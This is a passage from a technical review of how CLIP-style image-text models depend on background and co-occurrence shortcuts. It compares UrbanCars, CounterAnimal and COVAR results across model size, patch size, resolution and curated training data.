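The correlation with model size falls only from 0.52 to 0.49 when the background is misleading, but it halves when the companion object is misleading. Larger models therefore seem to cope with an unusual background almost as well as with a usual one, but seem not to overcome the co-occurrence shortcut. Sarridis and colleagues interpret the model-size column as a sign that larger models get better at exploiting context. If that were true of the background, we would expect size to help much less when the background is misleading. The correlation only compares rankings,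 so it doesn't show how many points a larger model gains.

### Comparisons that change only the model's size

To avoid the confounding, Sarridis and colleagues found 11 sets of models that share a family, training data, patch size and image size, and differ only in the size of the Vision Transformer. In the table, B, L, H, g and bigG run from smallest to largest, and "g-opt" is the largest SigLIP 2 model. SigLIP is Google's variant of CLIP, trained by scoring each image-caption pair separately instead of against the whole batch. CLIPA is a way of training CLIP with less compute.

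| Family and training data | Image size | Encoders | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 224 | L, H, g, bigG | 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0%, 78.4% |
| CLIP, CommonCrawl-2.5B | 224 | L, H, bigG | 48.0%, 26.8%, 55.6% |
| CLIPA, DataComp-1B | 224 | L, H, bigG | 52.8%, 79.2%, 58.4% |
| CLIPA, DataComp-1B | 336 | L, H, bigG | 58.4%, 78.4%, 58.4% |
| SigLIP, WebLI-10B | 256 | B, L | 61.6%, 36.8% |
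| SigLIP, WebLI-10B | 384 | B, L | 67.2%, 56.8% |
| SigLIP 2, WebLI-10B | 256 | B, L, g-opt | 82.4%, 34.4%, 50.4% |
| SigLIP 2, WebLI-10B | 384 | B, L, g-opt | 78.4%, 38.4%, 73.6% |
| SigLIP 2, WebLI-10B | 512 | B, L | 77.6%, 52.0% |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP 2 | 224 | H, bigG | 46.1%, 52.0% |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP 2 | 378 | H, bigG | 76.8%, 31.2% |

Comparing every two models in the same row gives 26 pairs. The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 of them, by 2.63 points on average. On UrbanCars it was better in 12, worse in 13 and equal in one, and its worst-group accuracy was 4.22 points lower on average. On CelebA it was 0.56 points worse on average.

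The average of −4.22 combines gains in some model families with losses in others, so the loss from scaling up is not a general property of CLIP-style models. Larger encoders gained 4.3 points on average in the first four rows, but lost 14.9 points among the SigLIP and SigLIP 2 models and 19.9 in the two MetaCLIP 2 comparisons. Part of this difference may be because the SigLIP rows start from a base-size model and the others start from a large or huge one.

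The 26 comparisons are also not all independent, because one model can appear in several. The ViT-H/14 trained on LAION-2B appears in three, so its low score affects all three. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) has a similar problem with its 48 tests of six CLIP models on eight datasets. It treats the effective sample size as closer to eight than 48, because a dataset's result tends to be the same for every model.

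The differences within a row are too large to be chance. Individual models' scores are all multiples of 0.8 points, which implies about 125 images per group and a sampling error of about 4 points. The differences also persist across resolutions, with SigLIP 2's large model the weakest in all three of its rows and CLIPA's huge model the strongest in both of its rows. Something specific to each model affects its score more than its size does.

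One possible explanation is a bias towards one class, as on Waterbirds. A model that tends to predict "sedan" whatever the scene will do badly on trucks, which lowers the minimum accuracy over the eight groups. The score of 26.8% is far below the 50% expected from guessing. Either strong reliance on both cues or a class bias could explain this, and accuracy on all eight groups would help to distinguish the two.

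The text encoder may also affect how larger models score, because developers usually enlarge both encoders together. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports that, in CLIP models trained on Conceptual 12M, zero-shot accuracy rose to a peak and then fell as the text encoder grew. The decline was clearest on tasks with closely related classes. Linear probes, which don't use the text encoder, showed no decline, so the image vectors were evidently no worse. If the same happens in models trained on billions of pairs, a larger model could lose zero-shot accuracy on UrbanCars without relying more on the background.

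### Model size on CounterAnimal

Wang and colleagues reached their more optimistic view of model size by comparing encoders trained on the same data. The table shows their results for LAION-2B, with the last two columns calculated from their accuracies.

| Image encoder | Easy | Hard | Drop | Error ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 73.18% | 53.18% | 20.00 | 1.75 | 2.40 |
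| ViT-L/14 | 82.23% | 66.27% | 15.96 | 1.90 | 2.36 |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.74% | 73.13% | 12.61 | 1.88 | 2.21 |
| ViT-g/14 | 86.81% | 73.32% | 13.49 | 2.02 | 2.39 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.57% | 76.96% | 10.61 | 1.85 | 2.11 |

The accuracy drop on unusual backgrounds nearly halves from the smallest encoder to the largest. The largest, ViT-bigG/14, makes far fewer mistakes, but an unusual background still multiplies its errors by 1.85, compared with 1.75 for ViT-B/16.

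The odds ratio compares the number of right answers per wrong answer on easy and hard photographs. ViT-B/16 gets 2.73 easy photographs right for each one it gets wrong, and 1.14 hard ones, which gives a ratio of 2.40. The odds ratio compares models with very different accuracies more fairly than the error ratio, which tends to rise as a model improves even if the background matters as much as before. By this measure, the largest encoder is somewhat less sensitive to the background than the smallest, though ViT-g/14 is not.

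Wang and colleagues also compared the models by effective robustness, since a drop depends on overall accuracy. They conclude that larger models and better data bring notably greater benefits than bigger datasets. A constant odds ratio, which corresponds to a line with a slope of one on the logit scale, gives a rough check on the size of the benefit. Drawn through ViT-B/16, that line predicts a hard accuracy of 74.6% for ViT-bigG/14. The larger model reaches 77.0%, which gives it about 2.4 points of effective robustness relative to ViT-B/16. Better general recognition accounts for about 7 of the 9.4 points by which the drop shrinks. Wang and colleagues fitted their line to many CLIP models, and a different slope would change this split.

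Among OpenAI's models, the evidence that larger models rely less on background is mixed. From ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14, the drop shrinks from 16.52 to 15.10 points, but the error ratio rises from 1.61 to 2.03 and the odds ratio from 2.09 to 2.47. Among the ResNets, the odds ratio falls unevenly from 2.59 for the ResNet-50 to 2.02 for the ResNet-50×64.

Two other ways of scoring change the figures, but the relative penalty does not shrink with model size under either. With OpenAI's 80 templates, the error ratio for the LAION-2B models rises from 1.61 for ViT-B/16 to 1.78 for ViT-g/14. (The published figures for ViT-bigG/14 are identical under both kinds of prompt, probably because of a copying error.) If every photograph counts equally, rather than every animal, the ratio rises from 1.95 for ViT-B/16 to 2.30 for ViT-bigG/14.

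### The number of pairs

LAION-400M and LAION-2B come from the same kind of web crawl, with similarly loose filtering, so comparing them mostly isolates the effect of the number of pairs. Sarridis and colleagues also tested models trained on 400 million pairs from MetaCLIP's selection of Common Crawl, a web archive, and on 2.5 billion pairs from the same source. In the next table, the CounterAnimal figures are drops (lower is better) and the UrbanCars figures are worst-group accuracies.

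| Test and encoder | About 400 million pairs | 2 billion or more pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CounterAnimal, ViT-B/16, LAION | 20.94 | 20.00 |
| CounterAnimal, ViT-L/14, LAION | 17.59 | 15.96 |
| UrbanCars, ViT-B/16, LAION | 66.4% | 67.2% |
| UrbanCars, ViT-B/16, Common Crawl | 71.2% | 70.8% |
| UrbanCars, ViT-B/32, LAION | 52.0% | 66.0% |
| UrbanCars, ViT-B/32, Common Crawl | 54.4% | 69.2% |

Training ViT-B/16 on five or six times as many pairs made almost no difference on either test. Its CounterAnimal error ratio went from 1.78 to 1.75, and the ratio for ViT-L/14 went from 1.92 to 1.90. When the encoder is held fixed, the two studies' results on data size are therefore much closer than their conclusions suggest.

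CounterAnimal used a model trained on LAION-400M to select its photographs, which could make other LAION-400M models look worse than they are. If so, the true benefit of moving to LAION-2B is smaller than 0.9 or 1.6 points.

ViT-B/32 is the exception, with gains of 14 and 15 points on UrbanCars. It divides an image into the fewest patches, and perhaps needs more examples to learn to recognise cars from such coarse input. CounterAnimal cannot confirm this, because its images were selected using the ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, which partly explains that model's large drop.

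The drop in accuracy from easy to hard photographs can mislead when models differ widely in overall accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested ViT-B/32 models trained on DataComp's full billion pairs and on a subset of 14 million. The model trained on the full set scored 75.96% on the easy photographs and 53.74% on the hard ones, a drop of 22.22 points. The model trained on the subset scored 25.91% and 11.65%, a drop of 14.26 points, which was smaller because it had fewer correct answers to lose. The odds ratios were similar, at 2.72 for the full set and 2.65 for the subset. Training on 70 times as much data made the model far better at recognising animals but left the relative effect of the background about the same.

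Longer training on the same pairs has a similar effect. Two versions of the LAION-2B ViT-g/14 differ mainly in training length. One processed about 12 billion examples, counting repeats, and the other about 34 billion. The version trained longer had a smaller drop (13.49 points versus 15.26) but a slightly higher error ratio (2.02 versus 1.94).

Li and colleagues found that one co-occurrence shortcut persists in a model trained on billions of pairs. Many photographs of cartons in ImageNet and LAION carry a watermark in Chinese characters. The researchers added a transparent watermark to ImageNet's test photographs and measured how much more often models recognised real cartons. The gain was 12 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M and 16 points for a ViT-H/14 trained on LAION-2B, which has five times as many pairs. ImageNet has only 50 test photographs of each class, so the difference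 between the models is two photographs. The watermark lowered accuracy over all 1,000 classes by 4.9 points for the smaller model and 3.6 points for the larger one, so scale did reduce the harm to overall accuracy.

### Model size on COVAR

COVAR, the benchmark of edited photographs, also provides an estimate of how often a model's mistakes are based on the background. Agarwal and colleagues tested three LAION-2B models on it. The rows for all images are calculated from the numbers they reported.

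| | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 | ViT-bigG/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new backgrounds | 59.7% | 60.2% | 61.6% |
| Background-driven share of errors | 16.9% | 16.4% | 17.8% |
| Background-driven errors, share of all images | 6.8% | 6.5% | 6.8% |
| Accuracy with smaller objects | 30.1% | 31.0% | 33.5% |
| Background-driven share of errors | 35.5% | 33.8% | 32.7% |
| Background-driven errors, share of all images | 24.8% | 23.3% | 21.7% |

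With objects at their normal size, larger models make slightly fewer mistakes, but the share caused by the background stays about the same. For small objects, that share is about 3 points lower in the largest model than in the smallest. OpenAI's models show a similar pattern at normal size, with shares of 15.6% for ViT-B/16 and 17.1% for ViT-L/14.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that scaling alone cannot remove background reliance. This is consistent with the roughly constant error ratios on CounterAnimal. However, the heatmaps may not show the background's role when a model confuses lookalikes.

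Increasing model size also improves accuracy less on COVAR than on CounterAnimal. From ViT-L/14 to ViT-bigG/14, accuracy rises by 1.9 points on COVAR's new backgrounds and by 10.7 points on CounterAnimal's hard photographs. Detail lost in the editing could explain some of this difference, since a larger encoder can't recover it.

### Patch size and resolution

For a Vision Transformer with 32-pixel patches and a 224-pixel input, the square around the car in an UrbanCars image is 3.5 patches wide, and the square around the co-occurring object is 1.75. With 16-pixel patches, both widths double, so the model has four times as many patches for distinguishing car body types. We should expect it to rely less on the background.

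Sarridis and colleagues compared 16-pixel and 32-pixel patches in seven pairs of base-size models. The larger patches lowered UrbanCars worst-group accuracy in six of the seven pairs, and by 6.8 points on average across all seven. The loss was 14.4, 16.8 and 21.6 points for models trained on the three sets of 400 million image-text pairs (LAION, MetaCLIP and OpenAI), but between 1.2 and 1.6 points for those trained on LAION-2B, CommonCrawl-2.5B and WebLI-10B. Fine patches therefore seem to matter less with billions of image-text pairs, though six model pairs are not many.

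DataComp is the exception, where the model with larger patches gained 9.2 points. That comparison is doubtful because the same model also did 4.5 points better on ImageNet, while in every other pair the model with larger patches did worse. Wang and colleagues' figures include a much weaker ViT-B/16 trained on a DataComp subset, and an average that included such a model would explain the reversal.

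On CounterAnimal, models with smaller patches have both a smaller accuracy drop and a lower error ratio. Between ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, the drop shrinks from 24.20 to 20.00 points and the error ratio from 1.89 to 1.75 for models trained on LAION-2B. For models trained on OpenAI's dataset, the drop shrinks from 23.51 to 16.52 points and the ratio from 1.76 to 1.61. These differences may be exaggerated because the reference model used to select the photographs was also a ViT-B/32.

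COVAR's evidence is less consistent. Two DataComp models had almost the same accuracy on new backgrounds, but the background-driven share of errors was 23.6% for ViT-B/32 and 14.2% for ViT-B/16. For OpenAI's models the order reversed, with 14.0% for ViT-B/32 and 15.6% for ViT-B/16. Agarwal and colleagues say that smaller patches consistently reduce background reliance. This holds for their results with small objects but not for OpenAI's pair with normal-size objects. Heatmaps made of 32-pixel patches also fit object outlines less closely, which could affect the measurement.

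Higher resolution has a weaker and less consistent effect. In 25 matched comparisons, it raised UrbanCars worst-group accuracy by 3.39 points on average. Accuracy rose 9.76 points from 256 to 384 pixels, fell 8.00 points from 224 to 240, and did not change from 224 to 384. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that extra spatial detail helps a model resist cues from the scene. However, UrbanCars scenes are only 256 pixels wide, so a model with a 384- or 512-pixel input mostly receives an enlarged copy. Any gain at those sizes comes from dividing the same picture into more patches.

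CounterAnimal's photographs can provide real detail at higher resolution, and the drop shrinks as resolution rises. For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, it falls from 15.10 points at 224 pixels to 13.21 at 336. For the ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B, raising the resolution to about 380 pixels reduces the drop from 9.42 to 6.56 points and the error ratio from 1.82 to 1.67. The same DFN model's background-driven share on COVAR barely changes, from 16.2% to 15.9%.

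### SigLIP 2, MetaCLIP 2 and Perception Encoder

Developers have continued to scale up and refine these models, so newer encoders offer another test. The table lists average scores from Sarridis and colleagues for several model families. The second UrbanCars figure is the spread within each family, and the MetaCLIP 2 row covers models trained on the MetaCLIP 2 dataset.

| Family | ImageNet | UrbanCars worst group |
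|---|---|---|
| CLIP Vision Transformers | 62.0% | 53.3% ± 18.3 |
| SigLIP | 79.7% | 67.9% ± 15.2 |
| SigLIP 2 | 82.1% | 60.1% ± 17.4 |
| MetaCLIP 2 | 77.4% | 49.7% ± 17.3 |
| Perception Encoder | 74.1% | 70.2% ± 6.3 |
| MobileCLIP2 | 78.8% | 80.1% ± 3.7 |

SigLIP 2 does better than SigLIP on ImageNet but worse on UrbanCars. The contrast is sharper between two individual models of the same "SO400M" shape, which both take 384-pixel images and were trained on WebLI. The SigLIP model scored 83.1% on ImageNet and 86.4% on UrbanCars' worst group, while the SigLIP 2 model scored 84.2% and 48.8%. They differ in patch size (14 and 16 pixels, respectively) and training recipe.

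MobileCLIP2, a family designed for phones, has the highest average on UrbanCars, although its developers also used heavily selected training data. A model does not have to be large or new to score well. The largest of the seven models with the best trade-offs among the three tests has 1.87 billion parameters, about half as many as the largest model tested.

On CounterAnimal, the SigLIP 2 model that Janouskova and colleagues tested loses 6.14 points of accuracy between the easy and hard photographs, which is among the smallest drops reported for a CLIP-style model. But its error rate rises from 4.50% to 10.64%, a factor of about 2.4, which is higher than for any of the LAION-2B models. This ratio is less stable, though, because the model makes so few errors on the easy photographs.

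On COVAR, the background-driven share of errors was 19.8% to 36.0% for four SigLIP 2 models and 14.0% to 17.8% for all but one of the 14 other models. Two of the four, with 16-pixel patches and high-resolution input, were accurate enough that they made background-driven errors on 7.1% of all images, close to the LAION-2B figures. The version with 32-pixel patches made them on 16.3%. Agarwal and colleagues write that higher resolution marginally reduces SigLIP 2's background reliance, but in their figures for small objects it rises slightly, from 36.8% at 384 pixels to 39.3% at 512.

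### Why UrbanCars and CounterAnimal disagree about model size

Results disagree partly because they use different measures. On CounterAnimal, most of the benefit of size disappears when error ratios or odds ratios replace the drop in accuracy from the easy group to the hard group. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars doesn't compare a hard group with an easy one, so a model can score badly either because it relies on background or co-occurrence cues or because its prompts fit some cars poorly.

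The number of classes also affects the results. On CounterAnimal, a model chooses among 1,000 names and often confuses similar animals. Larger encoders tend to tell these animals apart better, which raises accuracy on both the easy and the hard photographs. This skill helps less on UrbanCars, which has only two classes and requires less detailed knowledge. With two classes, a bias towards one class can also sharply reduce worst-group accuracy. CounterAnimal averages over 45 animals, so difficulty with one of them has little effect on the score.

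The two benchmarks also use different images. A larger encoder may classify the difficult poses in CounterAnimal's natural photographs more accurately without relying any less on the background. UrbanCars avoids this problem by pasting the same kinds of cars at the same size onto every scene, but the results look artificial and always include a second cue. The correlations by type of image suggest that this second cue causes much of the disagreement, because model size helps nearly as much with an unusual background as with a usual one.

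On UrbanCars, the LAION-2B ViT-H/14 has a worst-group accuracy 24 points below that of the smaller ViT-L/14. But it beats ViT-L/14 on both the easy and the hard photographs in CounterAnimal, and the two models have almost the same share of background-driven errors on COVAR. A general increase in background reliance would have appeared in all three tests, so the lower accuracy on UrbanCars more likely comes from the companion objects or from how ViT-H/14 interprets the names of the cars.

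## How much curated training data helps

Adding more pairs from the same kind of web crawl barely changed how much the background affected a model of a given design. Three groups of researchers credit better results to curation, which changes which pairs the model learns from. Wang and colleagues found that CLIP models trained on DataComp or DFN data were more accurate on CounterAnimal and had smaller drops in accuracy than other models with the same encoders. Sarridis and colleagues found that a model trained on a curated dataset of about 2 billion pairs scored 25 points higher on UrbanCars' worst group than one trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size, a gap they consider "attributable to curation alone". Agarwal and colleagues write that models trained on curated data rely less on the background in COVAR.

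The argument for curation is that many web captions describe their pictures badly. If "polar bear" often appears under pictures of empty glaciers or souvenir shops, the model learns only a weak link between the words and the animal. Removing those pairs should strengthen that link, so a smaller, cleaner dataset could be more useful than a larger one.

### How the filters choose pairs

DataComp began as a competition with an unusual rule. According to Wolfram's *OpenCLIP Multi-domain Feature Extractor Trained on DataComp-1B Data*, entrants kept the training method and computing budget fixed and varied only the dataset, aiming for the best zero-shot performance across many tasks. The selection behind DataComp-1B works as follows:

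1. Start with CommonPool, a large pool of image-caption pairs from Common Crawl.
2. Use an existing CLIP model to calculate the similarity between each image and its own caption, called the CLIP score.
3. Keep the pairs with high scores and discard the rest.

A model trained on the resulting billion pairs reached 79.2% on ImageNet.

A data filtering network (DFN) is trained specifically to score pairs and is used in place of the ready-made CLIP model. The DFN-2B and DFN-5B datasets consist of high-scoring pairs from large web crawls. A later version, DFNDR-2B, adds "dataset reinforcement", which supplements the selected pairs with extra training signals.

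MetaCLIP's developers balanced the subjects in their training data instead of scoring each image-text pair. They used a list of metadata to select pairs from Common Crawl, aiming to reproduce the mix of subjects in OpenAI's unreleased dataset, which OpenAI had balanced by capping each search query at 20,000 pairs.

None of these rules is based on whether an animal appears in varied surroundings. Sarridis and colleagues describe 24 training sets, including one made of LAION images selected for predicted beauty, and their descriptions include no filter for varied backgrounds. So if curation reduces models' reliance on backgrounds, it does so indirectly.

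### Why these filters might affect background reliance

Wang and colleagues' linear model of CLIP gives a way to work out what removing bad captions would do. Suppose a share q of the training pairs have captions unrelated to their images. Those pairs contribute nothing, on average, to the covariance between images and captions, so they weaken the link to the object and the link to the background by the same factor. An image's similarity to the prompt for class $y'$ becomes

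$$s(y') = (1-q)\,y'\left[(1+\sigma_o^2)\,z_o + c\,z_b\right]$$

The factor $1-q$ doesn't change which class has the higher score, so with unlimited data, removing unrelated captions would make no difference to the classifier. With limited data or training time, removing them would help the model learn the right weights sooner, including the weight on the background. We should expect a model trained on the filtered data to recognise animals better overall without becoming less sensitive to the background.

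A CLIP-score filter could strengthen a background shortcut. If the CLIP model that scores the pairs associates polar bears with snow, it will tend to score a bear on snow higher than a bear on grass. For example, if a pool has 900 polar bears on snow and 100 on grass, and the filter keeps 40% of the first group but only 20% of the second, the share on snow rises from 90% to 94.7% (360 of 380). In the linear model with a strong background (strength 2), accuracy on bears away from snow then falls from 28.9% to 23.6%. These filter rates are invented, so counting the backgrounds before and after filtering would be needed to show whether something similar happens in practice.

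A scoring filter could also help by removing pictures of snow captioned "polar bear" that contain no bear, since those pairs link the words to the scenery alone. But Dai and Joshi found that CLIP already associates the name with empty glaciers, so a CLIP-based filter may remove these pairs less reliably than pairs whose captions are unrelated to the picture.

Balancing subjects by capping the number of pairs for each one can make a background less specific to one subject, but it leaves each subject's own mix of backgrounds about the same. Suppose a pool has 100,000 pairs showing polar bears and 5,000 showing arctic foxes, with 90% of each on snow. Capping each subject at 20,000 randomly chosen pairs still leaves about 90% of the polar bears on snow, but it lowers the ratio of polar bears to arctic foxes on snow from 20:1 to about 4:1.

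### CounterAnimal results by training set

The table compares four ViT-L/14 models on CounterAnimal. The accuracies and drops are from Wang and colleagues, and the two ratios are calculated from those figures.

| Training set | Easy | Hard | Drop | Error ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 82.23% | 66.27% | 15.96 | 1.90 | 2.36 |
| OpenAI's set | 85.38% | 70.28% | 15.10 | 2.03 | 2.47 |
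| DFN-2B | 90.77% | 80.55% | 10.22 | 2.11 | 2.37 |
| DataComp-1B | 89.29% | 79.90% | 9.39 | 1.88 | 2.10 |

The models trained on DFN-2B and DataComp-1B have drops 5 to 6.5 points smaller than the other two. They are much better at recognising the animals, even though DataComp-1B has half as many pairs as LAION-2B. Compared with the LAION-2B model, the DataComp model makes 40% fewer errors on both the easy and the hard photographs. The DFN-2B model makes 48% fewer on the easy photographs and 42% fewer on the hard ones.

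An unusual background therefore still roughly doubles the error rate. Measured by odds ratio, DataComp has a modest advantage over LAION-2B, and DFN-2B has none. If the DataComp model had the LAION-2B model's odds ratio, its hard accuracy would be about 78.0%. Its actual hard accuracy is 79.9%, or 1.9 points higher, so better general recognition accounts for about 4.6 points of the 6.6-point reduction in the drop. For DFN-2B, better general recognition accounts for the whole reduction.

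Results for other encoders are similar. Among the ViT-B/16 models, the drop shrinks from 20.00 points with LAION-2B to 16.12 with DataComp-1B and 14.42 with DFN-2B, while the error ratio rises from 1.75 to 1.82 and 1.96. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 has the lowest error ratio of the four, at 1.61. The ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B has a smaller drop than the one trained on LAION-2B (9.42 points against 12.61) and a lower odds ratio (2.04 against 2.21). But DFN-5B has more than twice as many pairs, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of filtering.

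Curating the training data can substitute for using a larger model. The DataComp ViT-L/14 beats the LAION-2B ViT-bigG/14, the largest encoder Wang and colleagues tested, by 1.7 points on the easy photographs and 2.9 on the hard ones. The DFN-2B ViT-B/16 roughly matches OpenAI's larger ViT-L/14 on both groups. Someone who wants to identify animals correctly on unusual backgrounds has good reason to choose a model trained on curated data, whether or not that model relies less on the background.

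The comparison also favours these filters in one respect. DataComp's competition rewarded zero-shot accuracy, and all 45 CounterAnimal animals are classes in ImageNet, the standard test of that accuracy, so filters that work well on ImageNet should also work well on these animals. Even so, some ImageNet classifiers remain competitive with curated CLIP models here. ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet, scored 89.12% on the easy photographs and 81.47% on the hard ones. The DFN-2B ViT-L/14 scored higher on the easy photographs (90.77%) but 0.9 points lower on the hard ones. The DataComp ViT-L/14 scored about the same as ConvNeXt-L on the easy photographs and 1.6 points lower on the hard ones.

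### The drop that remains after masking

The hard photographs may be harder for reasons other than their backgrounds, so the stable error ratio does not prove that curated models rely on the background as much as other models do. Masking gives some evidence about how much of the remaining drop comes from the photographs themselves.

When Rubinstein and colleagues removed the backgrounds, the drop for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 nearly halved, but the drops for the DataComp ViT-L/14 (around 10 points) and the DFN-5B ViT-H/14 (around 6) barely changed. They argue that background reliance cannot be the only source of these two models' drops. It seems reasonable to go further and infer that little of either drop comes from the background, and that the DataComp model may rely on the background less than OpenAI's does.

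There are two reasons to be cautious about this inference. First, Rubinstein and colleagues plot only the drops for these two models, not the underlying accuracies. Masking can help by removing a misleading scene and hurt by cutting off part of the animal, so the drop could be unchanged because the two effects cancel out. Second, the small effect of masking is not unique to models trained on filtered data. Janouskova and colleagues found that cropping reduced SigLIP2's drop by only 0.4 points, and SigLIP2 trained on WebLI, which Sarridis and colleagues describe as a web crawl and not as a filtered set.

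The DFN-5B figure is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues report a drop of 9.42 points for a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B, while Rubinstein and colleagues report about 6. The model name in Rubinstein and colleagues' results specifies QuickGELU, an activation function (the function a network applies to intermediate values). Wang and colleagues may have loaded the same weights with a different activation function, which would lower accuracy. This might explain why their DFN-5B ViT-H/14 scored 88.55% on the easy photographs, less than the smaller ViT-L/14 trained on DFN-2B.

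### The 25-point gap on UrbanCars

Sarridis and colleagues' strongest result in favour of curation is that models trained on DFNDR-2B average 78.7% worst-group accuracy, while models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B average 54.1%. They call CommonCrawl-2.5B unfiltered, but it probably is not.

The CommonCrawl-2.5B models in Sarridis and colleagues' comparison are probably MetaCLIP models, in which case the 25-point gap is between two curated datasets. MetaCLIP's developers also built a dataset of 2.5 billion pairs from Common Crawl, and the Hugging Face model card *metaclip h14 fullcc2.5b* describes a ViT-H/14 MetaCLIP model applied to 2.5 billion Common Crawl data points. The CommonCrawl-2.5B label seems to cover only standard CLIP Vision Transformers, because the average scores of the five sizes, from ViT-B/32 to ViT-bigG/14, match the dataset's published averages on all three tests.

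The models also differ in design. Sarridis and colleagues cite the MobileCLIP2 paper as the source of DFNDR-2B. The averages for DFNDR-2B and MobileCLIP2 are within 1.5 points of each other on all three tests, so most of the DFNDR-2B models are probably MobileCLIP2 models. The gap therefore reflects the filter, reinforcement, encoder design and training recipe together.

Other datasets of similar size do not show a consistent advantage for curation. The table gives their average worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars.

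| Approximate size | Unfiltered or loosely filtered | Curated |
|---|---|---|
| 400 million | LAION-400M: 60.3% | OpenAI's set: 48.7%; MetaCLIP: 47.5% |
| 1 billion | CommonPool: 62.0% | DataComp: 62.0% |
| 2 to 2.5 billion | LAION-2B: 62.2% | DFN-2B: 62.8%; DFNDR-2B: 78.7%; MetaCLIP 2: 49.7% |

At 400 million pairs, the loosely filtered set leads by more than 11 points. DFN-2B, which uses a filtering network without reinforcement, is only 0.6 points ahead of LAION-2B. DataComp and CommonPool have the same average although the DataComp models are 23 points more accurate on ImageNet. Each average covers a different mix of encoders, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of the data.

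Comparing models with the same encoder is fairer, so the next table gives UrbanCars worst-group accuracy for Vision Transformers trained on four datasets. The three larger DataComp models belong to the CLIPA family, which uses a different training recipe.

| Encoder | LAION-2B | CommonCrawl-2.5B (probably MetaCLIP) | DataComp-1B | DFN-5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 66.0% | 69.2% | 70.4% | — |
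| ViT-B/16 | 67.2% | 70.8% | 61.2% | — |
| ViT-L/14 | 72.8% | 48.0% | 52.8% | — |
| ViT-H/14 | 48.8% | 26.8% | 79.2% | 84.8% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 78.4% | 55.6% | 58.4% | — |

DataComp beats LAION-2B with two encoders and does worse with three, by 20 points in two of those three. The CommonCrawl-2.5B models are slightly better than the LAION-2B models at the base size but more than 20 points worse at the larger sizes. The strongest result for curation is the DFN-5B ViT-H/14, which is 36 points ahead of the LAION-2B ViT-H/14. But the LAION-2B ViT-H/14 is also far behind the LAION-2B ViT-L/14 and ViT-bigG/14, so part of that lead comes from an unusually poor LAION-2B model.

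Sarridis and colleagues made a similar comparison with seven groups of models and concluded that models trained on curated and larger datasets tend to be more robust. They held model family, image resolution and patch size constant within each group, but they do not list encoder size among their controls. A group of CLIP models with 14-pixel patches could therefore mix ViT-L with ViT-bigG, whose scores on UrbanCars differ widely.

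Six models rank in the top 20 on both UrbanCars and CelebA. Four were trained on WebLI-10B, one on LAION-2B, and one on DFN-5B, the only one of these datasets that Sarridis and colleagues describe as curated. This fits the conclusion that the choice of dataset matters, but it does not show that filtering is necessary to do well.

The choice of prompts may also change how the datasets rank. OpenAI's models averaged 48.7% when Sarridis and colleagues used six car types as prompts. When Rubinstein and colleagues used the names of individual car models, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 87.2%, slightly above the best of those six models. Captions in one dataset may use words such as "compact car" or "pickup" more consistently than captions in another, which would affect the score without changing how the image encoder treats the background.

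### Background-driven errors on COVAR

Agarwal and colleagues base their claim on the share of errors that they attribute to the background using heatmaps. The table shows their results for the four ViT-L/14 models with 224-pixel images. The columns for all images are calculated from the reported accuracies and shares.

| Training set | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Background-driven share of errors | Share of all images | Same share of errors, smaller objects | Share of all images, smaller objects |
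|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 59.7% | 16.9% | 6.8% | 35.5% | 24.8% |
| OpenAI's set | 56.5% | 17.1% | 7.4% | 30.1% | 21.6% |
| DFN-2B | 59.1% | 15.7% | 6.4% | 29.6% | 20.4% |
| DataComp-1B | 62.2% | 15.7% | 5.9% | 30.2% | 20.4% |

On new backgrounds, the four shares differ by only 1.4 percentage points. Raising the input resolution of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 from 224 to 336 pixels lowers its share from 17.1% to 15.3%, a slightly larger change than switching from OpenAI's data to DataComp. With smaller objects, the two curated sets do clearly better than LAION-2B and about as well as OpenAI's data.

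The ViT-H/14 models also differ little at normal object size, with a background-driven share of 16.2% for DFN-5B and 16.4% for LAION-2B. The gap widens with smaller objects, where the share is 29.4% for DFN-5B and 33.8% for LAION-2B. Curation may therefore help somewhat when the animal is small in the picture, although the heatmaps are least reliable in those cases.

Results for the smallest encoder, ViT-B/32, contradict the claim that curation reduces background reliance. Backgrounds drive 23.6% of errors with DataComp-1B and 14.0% with OpenAI's set. The DataComp model is 7.9 points more accurate on the new backgrounds, yet its background-driven errors affect 10.4% of all images, compared with 7.3% for OpenAI's model. With smaller objects, half of the DataComp model's errors are background-driven. The two models take different image sizes (256 and 224 pixels), so curation may not be the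 only cause of the difference.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that data quality affects shortcuts as much as model size does. That effect may be small, because they also found that larger models kept almost the same background-driven share. They call for training data that separates objects from their typical contexts, but they did not test this, since none of the datasets they compared was selected in that way. ObjectNet, which they cite as an example, is a test set.

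### Balancing attributes before training

Balancing the data directly would mean selecting pairs so that each animal appears equally often on each background. In the linear model, with a strong background and 90% of the bears on snow, balancing would raise accuracy on the unusual background from 28.9% to 84.1%, but lower it on the usual one from 99.2% to 84.1%.

This also suggests why existing filters have not moved in that direction. If 90% of the test photographs also show the usual background, the model trained on unbalanced data has an average accuracy of 92.2%, compared with 84.1% for the model trained on balanced data. A competition that ranks datasets by average accuracy on ordinary photographs would rank the unbalanced dataset higher, because the background is useful evidence in those photographs.

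Balancing also uses up data. With 900 polar bears on snow and 100 on grass, discarding pictures until the groups are equal leaves only 200. Weighting is less wasteful: each snow picture counts 5/9 as much as before and each grass picture counts five times as much. But a few pictures then dominate the training. The usual formula for effective sample size, with $w_i$ as the weight of picture i, gives

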